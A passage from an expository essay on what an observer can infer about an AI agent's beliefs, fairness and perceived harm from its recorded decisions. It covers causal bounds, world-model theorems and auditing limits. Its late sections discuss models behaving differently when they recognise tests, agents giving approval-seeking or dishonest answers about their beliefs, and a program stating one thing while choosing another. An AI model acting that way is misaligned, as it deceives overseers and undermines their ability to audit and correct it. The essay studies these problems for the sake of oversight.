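An observer who assumed that the recorded reward was the agent's goal, and that the agent would pursue it everywhere, would have predicted that it would go for the coin. Theorem 1 would not have supported this prediction. No training level had the coin in the middle, so P(z) is 0 for that position, and the preference gap between any two decisions could be anything from −1 to 1. The theorem also can't exclude any decision for the agent trained with 2% random levels, because P(z) is at most 0.02 for any new position, far below the one half needed. In practice, though, that agent's behaviour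 with a moved coin had become much easier to predict.

Later experiments with the game found other remedies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure, then trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20%. This agent also went for coins in the rest of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, rewarded the agent only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, but let it keep learning, without reward, on levels with the coin elsewhere. It reports that the agent learned to go for the coin. This test is easier than the original, in which the agent saw no levels of the new kind before testing.

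## What behaviour reveals about perceived harm and fairness

The hospital may also want to know how the program judges its own decisions, such as whether it believes that a treatment harms some patients, or that minority patients would do better on the same treatment if they belonged to the majority. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can infer about such beliefs. They consider it conceivable that people could hold AI systems morally accountable for the harm and unfairness those systems cause.

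An agent's beliefs about harm and fairness are harder to infer than its choices. Suppose treatment d1 works for 60% of patients and d0 for 40%. A program that maximises recovery picks d1 whichever patients those are, but the harm d1 does depends on how much the two groups overlap. If d1 works for everyone who would do well on d0, it harms nobody. If the groups don't overlap, 40% of patients would have been better off on d0.

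No patient receives both treatments, so the record never includes both outcomes for the same person. Grounding makes the program's beliefs about each treatment's results correct, but it doesn't determine how the program pairs those results within a patient. Predicting the program's choice requires only beliefs about what Pearl calls "doing", whereas the hospital's question concerns what he calls "imagining".

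### Whether a patient would have done better in another group

Bellot and colleagues adapt an idea that Kusner and colleagues set out in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). In their version, a decision is fair to a person, according to the agent's world model, if it would lead to the same expected utility had that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. Let z0 be the patient's own group, z1 the other group and c the rest of the context. The counterfactual fairness gap is

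Υ(d, c) = Ê[Y_{d,z1} | z0, c] − Ê[Y_d | z0, c]

Y_d is the patient's outcome on treatment d, and Y_{d,z1} is the outcome the same patient would have had on d as a member of group z1. If the gap is positive, then in the program's model, patients in group z0 would have done better in group z1.

By grounding, the second average equals the recorded one, E_d[Y | z0, c]. The first average describes z0 patients in a group they don't belong to. The record contains no such cases, so this average can be anything from 0 to 1. This gives Theorem 5:

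−E_d[Y | z0, c] ≤ Υ(d, c) ≤ 1 − E_d[Y | z0, c]

The bound is tight because in some valid models every z0 patient would do well if their group changed to z1, and in others every one would do badly. The interval is always 1 wide and contains 0. Theorem 1 can give a narrower interval because it averages over all patients, including those who already had Z = z. The fairness gap covers only patients whose value of Z would have to change, so how common z1 is in the record doesn't affect the bound.

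Suppose d1 works for 60% of minority patients (z0) and 90% of majority patients (z1), and the program sees only which group a patient belongs to. The gap for minority patients is then between −0.6 and 0.4. Two quite ordinary world models fit this record:

- In the first, ethnic group has no effect on recovery. Parents determine both a patient's ethnic group and where the patient grew up, and more minority patients grew up near polluting factories, which makes d1 less effective. The gap is 0.
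- In the second, upbringing makes no difference, but staff give minority patients less follow-up care. Minority patients would have had a 90% success rate in the majority group, so the gap is 0.3.

The appendix to Bellot and colleagues' paper restates the theorem with the recorded average for z1 in place of z0. In this example, that version would give an interval from −0.9 to 0.1 and wrongly exclude the second model. The derivation gives the formula in the main text, not the one in the appendix.

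Bellot and colleagues say that an AI system "intends" to be fair if its gap is 0 for every decision and context. An observer can never show that a system fails this test, because the interval of possible gaps always contains 0. The observer also can't show that the system comes close to passing, because the interval has width 1 and so always includes a gap of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

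An assumption about causes can settle the question. Suppose the two groups are women and men, with the same success rates of 60% and 90%. Chance at conception determines a person's sex, so it may be reasonable to assume that sex and recovery share no hidden causes. The men's success rate is then the rate the women would have had as men, so the gap is exactly 0.3. The assumption would fail if, for example, women came to the clinic only when they were more seriously ill. The program's world model would also have to include this assumption, as with the one about exercise.

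### Direct discrimination

Bellot and colleagues also consider a measure that asks about doing instead of imagining. The direct discrimination gap compares two interventions on the whole population:

Ψ(d, c) = Ê[Y | do(d, z1, c)] − Ê[Y | do(d, z0, c)]

Both interventions set the other variables to c, so the gap leaves out any influence group membership has through them, for example through income. Bellot and colleagues connect this measure to the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits using a protected attribute in a decision. They connect counterfactual fairness to disparate impact, which concerns equal outcomes.

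By the no-assumption bound, the average for z1 is at least E_d[Y | z1, c] · P(z1, c) and at most this amount plus 1 − P(z1, c), and likewise for z0. Subtracting the highest value for z0 from the lowest for z1 gives the lower bound in Theorem 9:

Ψ(d, c) ≥ E_d[Y | z1, c] · P(z1, c) − E_d[Y | z0, c] · P(z0, c) + P(z0, c) − 1

The upper bound comes from subtracting the lowest value for z0 from the highest for z1:

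Ψ(d, c) ≤ E_d[Y | z1, c] · P(z1, c) − E_d[Y | z0, c] · P(z0, c) + 1 − P(z1, c)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients belong to the minority and there are no other variables to hold fixed. d1 works for 60% of the minority patients (180) and 90% of the majority patients (630). It would work for 630 to 930 patients if everyone belonged to the majority, and for 180 to 880 if everyone belonged to the minority. The gap is therefore between −0.25 and 0.75. The hospital can rule out the possibility that the program believes majority membership lowers the success rate by more than 25 percentage points, which it couldn't do with the counterfactual gap.

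But this interval always contains 0 too, which Bellot and colleagues don't point out. The lower bound can be rewritten as

E_d[Y | z1, c] · P(z1, c) + (1 − E_d[Y | z0, c]) · P(z0, c) − 1

The first two terms sum to at most P(z1, c) + P(z0, c), which can't exceed 1, so the lower bound is never above 0. Swapping the two groups shows that the upper bound is never below 0. The next table applies both measures to d1, with the minority still 30% of patients.

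| Success rate, minority | Success rate, majority | Counterfactual gap for minority patients | Direct discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.60 to 0.40 | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.90 to 0.10 | −0.34 to 0.66 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Even in the last row, where the treatment cures every majority patient and no minority patient, the program's internal model may contain no effect of group membership. A hidden cause could account for the whole difference, just as a hidden trait could account for all the deaths in the AZT study.

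The width of the interval is 2 − P(z0, c) − P(z1, c), so it grows as the context becomes more specific. If c covers half the patients in each group, with success rates of 60% and 90% as before, the gap can be from about −0.63 to 0.88.

### Harm compared with a default

On the counterfactual comparative account, a decision harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson used this idea in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), and Bellot and colleagues apply it to an agent's world model. When the outcome is simply good or bad, the perceived harm of decision d is the probability that d fails for a patient for whom a default d0 would have worked:

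Ω(d, d0, c) = P̂(Y_d0 = 1, Y_d = 0 | c)

The default might be the treatment that doctors would otherwise give. In the first medical case, d1 works for 600 of 1,000 typical patients in the old clinic and d0 for 400. The program could pair these results in different ways:

| Which treatments work for the patient | Patients if d1 harms as few as possible | Patients if d1 harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
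| Both | 400 | 0 |
| Only d1 | 200 | 600 |
| Only d0 | 0 | 400 |
| Neither | 400 | 0 |

The perceived harm of d1 is therefore between 0 and 0.4. The program prefers d1 by 0.2 in both columns, so its choices don't show which column is closer to its beliefs.

In general, d can't harm more patients than the default works for, or more than d fails for. If the default works for more patients than d does, d must harm at least the difference. Therefore

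max{0, E_d0[Y | c] − E_d[Y | c]} ≤ Ω(d, d0, c) ≤ min{E_d0[Y | c], 1 − E_d[Y | c]}

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved bounds of this form in 2000 for what Pearl called probabilities of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that, when an action and an outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the action. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the action would have produced the outcome in a case where neither occurred. Perceived harm corresponds to the probability of necessity and sufficiency, the chance that the outcome would occur with the action but not without it. Here the action is giving the default instead of d, and the outcome is recovery.

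The interval for harm is never more than 0.5 wide. It shrinks to a single value if either treatment always works or always fails, because the results can then be paired in only one way.

Bellot and colleagues also define causal harm, which is a probability of sufficiency. Among patients who did well on the default, it is the share who, in the program's world model, would have had a bad outcome under d. Since the program's choices are random within a context, this share is Ω divided by the success rate of the default. In the first medical case, it can be anything from 0 to 0.4/0.4 = 1, so the record does not constrain it.

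### An error in the published theorem

Theorem 6, as the preprint states it, gives different bounds for Ω:

max{0, E_d[Y | c] + E_d0[Y | c] − 1} ≤ Ω(d, d0, c) ≤ min{E_d[Y | c], E_d0[Y | c]}

The conference version by Bellot and colleagues has the same upper bound in its main text and appendix. These bounds can't be right. Under them, the harm would be 1 when d and the default both always succeed, although nobody could have done better, and 0 when the default always succeeds and d always fails, although d harms everyone.

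The proof correctly reduces harm to the probability that the default succeeds and d fails, but the bounds it gives are for the probability that both succeed. The next table compares the two sets of bounds.

| Case | Success rate of d0 | Success rate of d | Harm of d, as published | Harm of d, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the default works | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
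| First medical case, d = d1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 |
| Second medical case, d = d1 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.33 to 0.47 | 0 to 0.13 |

The error has no effect in the first medical case because the two success rates happen to add up to 1. In the second, the two intervals don't overlap. A hospital that used the published formula would conclude that the program believes d1 harms at least a third of patients, but the true limit is about 13%.

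### What an auditor could infer from logs

Bellot and colleagues write in the introduction to the conference version that an observer provably can't infer an AI system's perception of fairness or harm from its behaviour alone. This is too strong for harm, since an auditor with the hospital's logs can often work out a useful upper limit on perceived harm.

The auditor can't prove that the program believes its preferred treatment harms anyone. A program that maximises recovery picks the treatment with the highest success rate in each context, so the default's rate can't be higher, and the lower bound on harm is 0. The upper bound is never above one half, and it is low if the preferred treatment rarely fails or the default rarely works.

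The lower bound can be positive when the program gives a worse treatment, for instance while exploring. If d1 is the default in the first medical case, the program must believe that giving d0 harms at least 20% of patients, and may believe that it harms as many as 60%.

The auditor can also measure harm by an outcome the program does not maximise. Suppose the program maximises recovery, and in the logs 95% of patients on the default avoid serious side effects, compared with 80% on the program's preferred treatment. If the program is also grounded with respect to side effects, it must believe that 15% to 20% of all patients would have serious side effects on its preferred treatment but avoid them on the default.

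Other recorded variables can narrow the interval for harm if the treatments don't influence them. In the first medical case, d1 works for everyone with healthy blood pressure, so it harms nobody in that group. Among the 600 patients with unhealthy blood pressure, each treatment works for 200. So if the treatments don't change anyone's blood pressure, d1 harms at most 200 of the 1,000 patients, half the earlier limit. World models A and B both reach this limit, because in each one d1 harms the 20% of patients with U = 3.

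These limits apply to the old clinic. In the new one, the 600 patients whose blood pressure the second drug changes could respond in any way, so the perceived harm of d1 can be anything from 0, as in model A, to 0.6, as in model B. In the second medical case, the drug changes the blood pressure of only 200 patients, so the upper limit is 0.2.

For fairness, the logs are more useful for checking the program's decisions than its beliefs about the effect of group membership. The auditor can see directly whether the program gives different groups different treatments, which neither fairness gap measures because both hold the treatment fixed. Suppose the program usually gives minority patients d0, although d1 has a higher success rate among minority patients with the same recorded inputs. If the logs include everything the program saw, the program is either wrong about the effects of the treatments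 or not maximising recovery. The auditor would then have evidence against the assumptions behind all these bounds, and a reason to investigate the program whatever it believes about fairness.

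## Whether trained AI systems meet the assumptions

The bounds apply to an agent that acts as if it had a causal world model, has correct beliefs about its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it, and picks the decision it rates highest. Bellot and colleagues cite three theorems on when an agent has a world model, which cover agents with consistent preferences over interventions, agents that do well in many environments, and agents that achieve many different goals. None was designed for an observer with records from a single environment.

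### Consistent preferences over interventions

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, imagine an observer who knows how a decision maker ranks every possible intervention, including conditional plans such as "d1 for patients with headaches and d0 for the rest". They prove that the ranking satisfies five axioms if and only if the decision maker acts as though it maximises expected utility in some causal model without loops.

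One axiom, cancellation, rules out inconsistent rankings. Suppose the program ranks "d1 for patients with headaches and d0 for the rest" above "d1 for everyone". These plans differ only for patients without headaches, so the program must rank d0 above d1 for them. It then can't rank "d0 for patients with headaches and d1 for the rest" above "d0 for everyone".

The other four axioms are about cause and effect. Roughly, the decision maker may be uncertain about the hidden causes but not about the equations, and expects each intervention to give every other variable a definite value. Setting a variable to the value it already has must change nothing, and no variable may affect itself through others.

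An observer can infer a program's causal beliefs from which options it is indifferent between. To learn whether the program's causal model predicts that the second drug cures headaches in a certain type of patient, we can test whether it prefers "give the drug and also remove the headache" to "give the drug". The program will be indifferent if its model predicts that the drug will remove the headache anyway, but also if its preferences don't depend on headaches. Halpern and Piermont show that the observer can identify the causal model uniquely only if this second kind of indifference never occurs.

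This theorem needs to be given how the program ranks conditional plans and interventions that no doctor can perform, such as removing a headache directly, but the hospital's records show only which treatment the program chose for each patient. The theorem also doesn't imply that the causal model is correct, so it supports the assumption of a world model but not the assumption of grounding. Its axioms may also be too strict for real systems. *General agents contain world models* noted in 2025 that most current AI systems don't meet the strong rationality conditions in Savage's older theorem of the same kind.

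### Success in many environments

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that the agent is competent rather than consistent. Their agent knows which shift has occurred and chooses a policy for it. Its regret is the expected utility it loses by not choosing the best policy. They prove that if an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of shifts, its policies determine the true causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the utility. If its regret is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate model. The model's error is proportional to δ when δ is small, and it may leave out weak causal links.

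The proof looks for the mixture of shifts at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the first medical case, suppose the hospital gives the second drug to a random share r of patients and tells the program the value of r, but not which patients take the drug. In the old clinic the program preferred d1 by 0.2. If Δ is its preference gap for d1 over d0 when everyone takes the drug, its gap is now

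0.2 · (1 − r) + Δ · r

With world model B, Δ is −0.4, so the program switches to d0 when r rises above one third. An observer who sees the switch can solve the equation for Δ. With world model A, the program chooses d1 at every value of r, so the hospital would have to add a shift that favours d0.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses a thermostat to explain why success under many shifts requires a world model. A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature only while the mechanisms around it don't change. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch it on whenever the room was cold and make the room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would have to keep track of what each mechanism does.

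If the program met Richens and Everitt's conditions, the hospital would hardly need the bounds, because it could run a trial of the second drug and expect the program to choose whatever worked best. For example, if the trial confirmed model A, choosing d0 would lower expected utility by 0.6, so a program with regret below 0.6 that always makes the same choice would have to choose d1. But the hospital can't tell from the old clinic's records whether the program's regret is low after such shifts, because programs with models A and B do equally well at that clinic.

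The theorem's set of shifts is also very large. It includes fixing or systematically altering any variable in the environment, whether or not the agent can see it. It also includes hiding some of the agent's inputs, and any random mixture of these changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer shifts to reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

They also assume that the decision doesn't affect the utility through other variables in the environment. A treatment that works by lowering blood pressure violates this condition. They expect the result to extend to such cases, because the condition mainly simplifies the proof.

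### Success at many goals

*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

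The paper proves that the policy of such an agent determines every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The next table gives this limit for a few cases.

| Longest goal, n | P = 0.5, no failures | P = 0.5, δ = 0.5 | P = 0.01, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

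Long goals reveal a lot about what an agent knows, even if it fails at many of them. But an agent that achieves 51-step goals as well as possible could still be off by 0.02 in estimating the probability of a rare side effect whose true probability is 0.01, so it may not know that the side effect exists. These are worst-case limits, and the error falls faster than the table shows when n is large and δ is close to 0.

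An observer extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot's action succeeds 70% of the time. The observer asks it to try the action 20 times, aiming for either "at least k successes" or "fewer than k", and to show its choice with its first move. The probability of at least 14 successes is about 61%, and of at least 15 about 42%. A perfectly competent robot therefore aims for "at least k" up to k = 14 and for "fewer than k" from k = 15. The switch shows that the success rate is about 14/20.

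This method gives no information about myopic agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action. The paper proves that even a perfect myopic agent need not have learned the transition probabilities. The hospital's program makes one decision per patient and always has the same goal, so it is more like these agents than like the robot.

An agent that achieves every goal in its environment may not know enough to cope with a change to it. Suppose each state includes a patient's blood pressure and symptoms at the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each combination is after each action, even if it doesn't know which one causes the other. But if a drug holds blood pressure at a set level, its effect on the symptoms depends on the direction of causation. The agent's success at many goals is consistent with either direction, as are the old clinic's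 records.

The paper tested a simplified version of the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from recorded sequences of random actions, and those trained on longer recordings could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for any agent. The average error of the extracted models was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the goal length at which an agent still did well on average. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small artificial environment, and a low average error can hide a large error about one transition.

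The theorem also recovers the real probabilities, while the bounds depend on the agent's beliefs. The paper gives a version for beliefs, which assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model. The same procedure then recovers that world model, whether or not it is correct. The hospital could use this version only if it could give the program many different goals and observe its actions.

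*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows by construction that when the competence assumption fails, a model can explain an agent's behaviour but differ from the real environment. It warns against trusting an extracted model without separately checking the agent's competence. It also argues that general agents tend to be near-optimal only at certain critical steps, so an observer should certify only the parts of the model that correspond to those steps.

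### Experiments on learned world models

Richens and Everitt describe an early experiment in which Li and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training.

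This is good evidence that the network used a representation of the current board. A world model must also describe how the environment changes, and *General agents contain world models* distinguishes representing a state from predicting what follows from it. Othello has fixed rules and no hidden causes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network would learn the right explanation for a correlation between blood pressure and recovery.

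Bellot and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues as evidence of world models, but its results are mixed. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on routes through a city could predict valid turns very well, but the street map implied by their predictions was incoherent. Good predictions on familiar routes therefore don't guarantee sensible behaviour when a road closes.

A more recent experiment looks at whether language models act on consistent beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas:

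- **Medicine:** whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, based on data from a US health survey.
- **A game of deception:** whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, based on the transcript.
- **Social science:** which of two experimental conditions produced the higher average result.

They asked for 16 responses to each case. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, phrased in several equivalent ways. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above 33%, asked whether to act when missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or asked whether it would accept a bet at 2:1 odds.

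Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represented the model's belief about each case. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

log-odds of choosing yes = a + b · (log-odds of z)

where a and b are the same for every case. This is a noisy choice around a threshold, much like the logit rule. They estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others.

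For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. Less capable models were much less predictable. Representing the belief with two numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. The predictions for capable models also remained accurate for a form of decision or an area that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula.

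These results make it more reasonable to treat a capable language model as an agent with beliefs and a stable choice rule. But z is a belief about a fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, while the bounds concern beliefs about the effects of interventions. World models A and B agree on every fact about the old clinic, so a test like this one could not tell them apart. A language model's beliefs can also be perfectly consistent but wrong, so the results don't show that language models are grounded.

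### Tests of the bounds themselves

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared the bounds with what a trained agent does after a shift. The numerical examples in the paper by Bellot and colleagues all use small, hand-built models.

The closest experiments make a single best prediction instead of ruling out decisions. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents ROTE, a method that represents an agent's behaviour as a short computer program and uses that program to predict the agent's next actions. ROTE predicted the actions of goal-directed language-model agents significantly better than rival methods did. Its accuracy fell in new environments, though it still did better than the alternatives. A method that is right most of the time can still fail to predict a dangerous action that a hospital wants to rule out.

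Testing the bounds would be fairly easy in a simulated clinic. Researchers could train a program on a known score, let it explore, compute the bounds, introduce the second drug and count how often the program chose a treatment that the bounds exclude. They would have to design the test carefully, because with records from only one environment, they can use Theorem 1 to predict only that an existing preference will persist. A program that looked up treatments in a fixed list would pass this test without any world model.

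A better test would use a case where the bounds predict that the agent's preference will reverse, as in the earlier example of the pressure clinic and the sugar clinic. A program with a fixed list would keep its old preference and fail the test.

### Language-model agents that use tools

The framework would fit less well if a hospital replaced its treatment program with a language-model agent that reads patients' files, searches databases, orders tests and writes prescriptions.

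One difficulty is that the log of a language-model agent in use contains requests, actions and replies, but usually no utility (a number for how well things went). The agent's goal may also change with each user's instructions. In an experiment, researchers can get around these problems by stating the payoffs in the instructions, as Smolin and Wilder did. They found that some weaker models seemed to act on a consistent belief but didn't apply the stated thresholds correctly. An observer who took the stated payoffs as such a model's utility would get the wrong bounds.

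Feedback is another difficulty. The agent orders a test, reads the result and then decides what to do next, so its decisions affect its later inputs. We can avoid a loop in the causal model by using separate variables for each step. Richens and Everitt also mention the option of treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision. Either way, the number of possibilities grows quickly. An agent with two options at each of ten steps has 1,024 possible sequences of actions, even before we count different responses to different test results. The records would have to include each sequence in each context to satisfy the conditions of Lemma 1.

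Some feedback happens outside any single task. If doctors learn that the agent ignores short notes, they may start writing longer ones, and last year's records will no longer describe the agent's inputs. Using a separate variable for each step doesn't help unless the observer also models how the doctors respond.

Randomness is less of a problem. A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so it may make different decisions in identical contexts. If the log contains all of the agent's inputs, the hospital can still apply Lemma 1 to the decisions that the agent makes often enough.

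But the agent may not learn those effects itself. A language model's parameters typically stay fixed during use, so it has no information about how earlier patients fared unless someone adds it to the input. The hospital could know from the log that d1 works for 60% of patients while the agent still relies on what it learned from medical texts. Grounding is therefore much less plausible for this agent than for a program that learned by treating patients in the same clinic.

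Assigning the agent a single world model may also be too simple. Smolin and Wilder let models reason about a case, then started several separate continuations from the same point, compared the beliefs in them, and found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning. Two conversations with the same language model could therefore involve different beliefs about the same patient, so the observer would need to decide which beliefs the bounds describe.

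### When tests differ from real use

Developers often have records only from tests. Suppose the hospital tests its agent on invented patients, whose files are all neat and complete, and then uses it on real patients, whose files contain gaps and spelling mistakes. Let Z = 1 mean that a file is messy. P(Z = 1) is 0 in the tests, so the preference gap for real patients can be anything from −1 to 1, and more tests with neat files wouldn't narrow that range.

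The gap could be large if the agent treats neat files as a sign that it is being tested. It might believe, for instance, that people check its decisions only in tests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for an AI system's ability to recognise tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models' written reasoning often showed this awareness, and that it made the models less likely to take covert actions. Good behaviour in tests may therefore overstate how well these models behave in real use.

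Adding messy files to the tests helps, but it matters how the hospital chooses them. Suppose 40% of the test files are messy because they come from one ward. The other 60% differ from them in unknown ways, so the hospital can't rule out any decision, as in the first medical case. If the hospital instead chooses at random which files are messy, and the agent has no other sign that it is in a test, the messy files represent all patients and the hospital can see directly what the agent does with them.

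The hospital can't be sure which signs the agent uses to recognise tests. It might randomise spelling mistakes while the agent relies on the dates or the names of the invented doctors. An agent can't behave differently in real use if its inputs are exactly like those in the tests and it has no other information, but it is difficult to make the inputs that similar.

### Asking the agent

Since behaviour leaves so much uncertain, the hospital could ask the agent what it believes. In the first medical case, suppose the program reports that after everyone takes the second drug, d1 would work for 80% of patients and d0 for 20%. If each figure is within ε of what the program believes, the preference gap is at least 0.6 − 2ε. The hospital could then exclude d0 if ε were below 0.3, but it cannot exclude any decision from the records alone.

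There is some evidence that such answers are informative. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities capable models stated were fairly good measures of the belief that best explained all their responses. But they asked about facts in familiar types of case and gave the models no reason to mislead anyone. An agent might be less reliable when asked how it would act in a new environment, especially if an honest answer could stop the hospital from using it.

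Training the agent to be honest may not solve this problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct.

One example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but they have no measurements of sunshine. The system could report what it believes, or it could give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. An honest system and one that sought the developers' approval would give the same answers whenever the developers judge correctly, so the feedback can't favour the honest one. The two can give different answers later, when the developers would judge wrongly. This resembles goal misgeneralisation,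 with honesty as the intended goal.

The hospital's staff can check the program's answers about the old clinic against the records, but they can't check its beliefs about patients taking the second drug. If the doctors expect d1 to work well for these patients, a program that has learned to give acceptable answers will say that it does, even if it believes the opposite and goes on to choose d0.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't imply that most trained agents are dishonest. Friedl and colleagues show that developers can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly under certain circumstances. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings, such as those used on the Othello network.

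The records can also expose some false answers. In the first medical case, a grounded program must believe that d1 would work for at least 40% of patients once everyone takes the second drug. If it answers 30%, the hospital knows that either the answer doesn't match the program's beliefs or the program isn't grounded.
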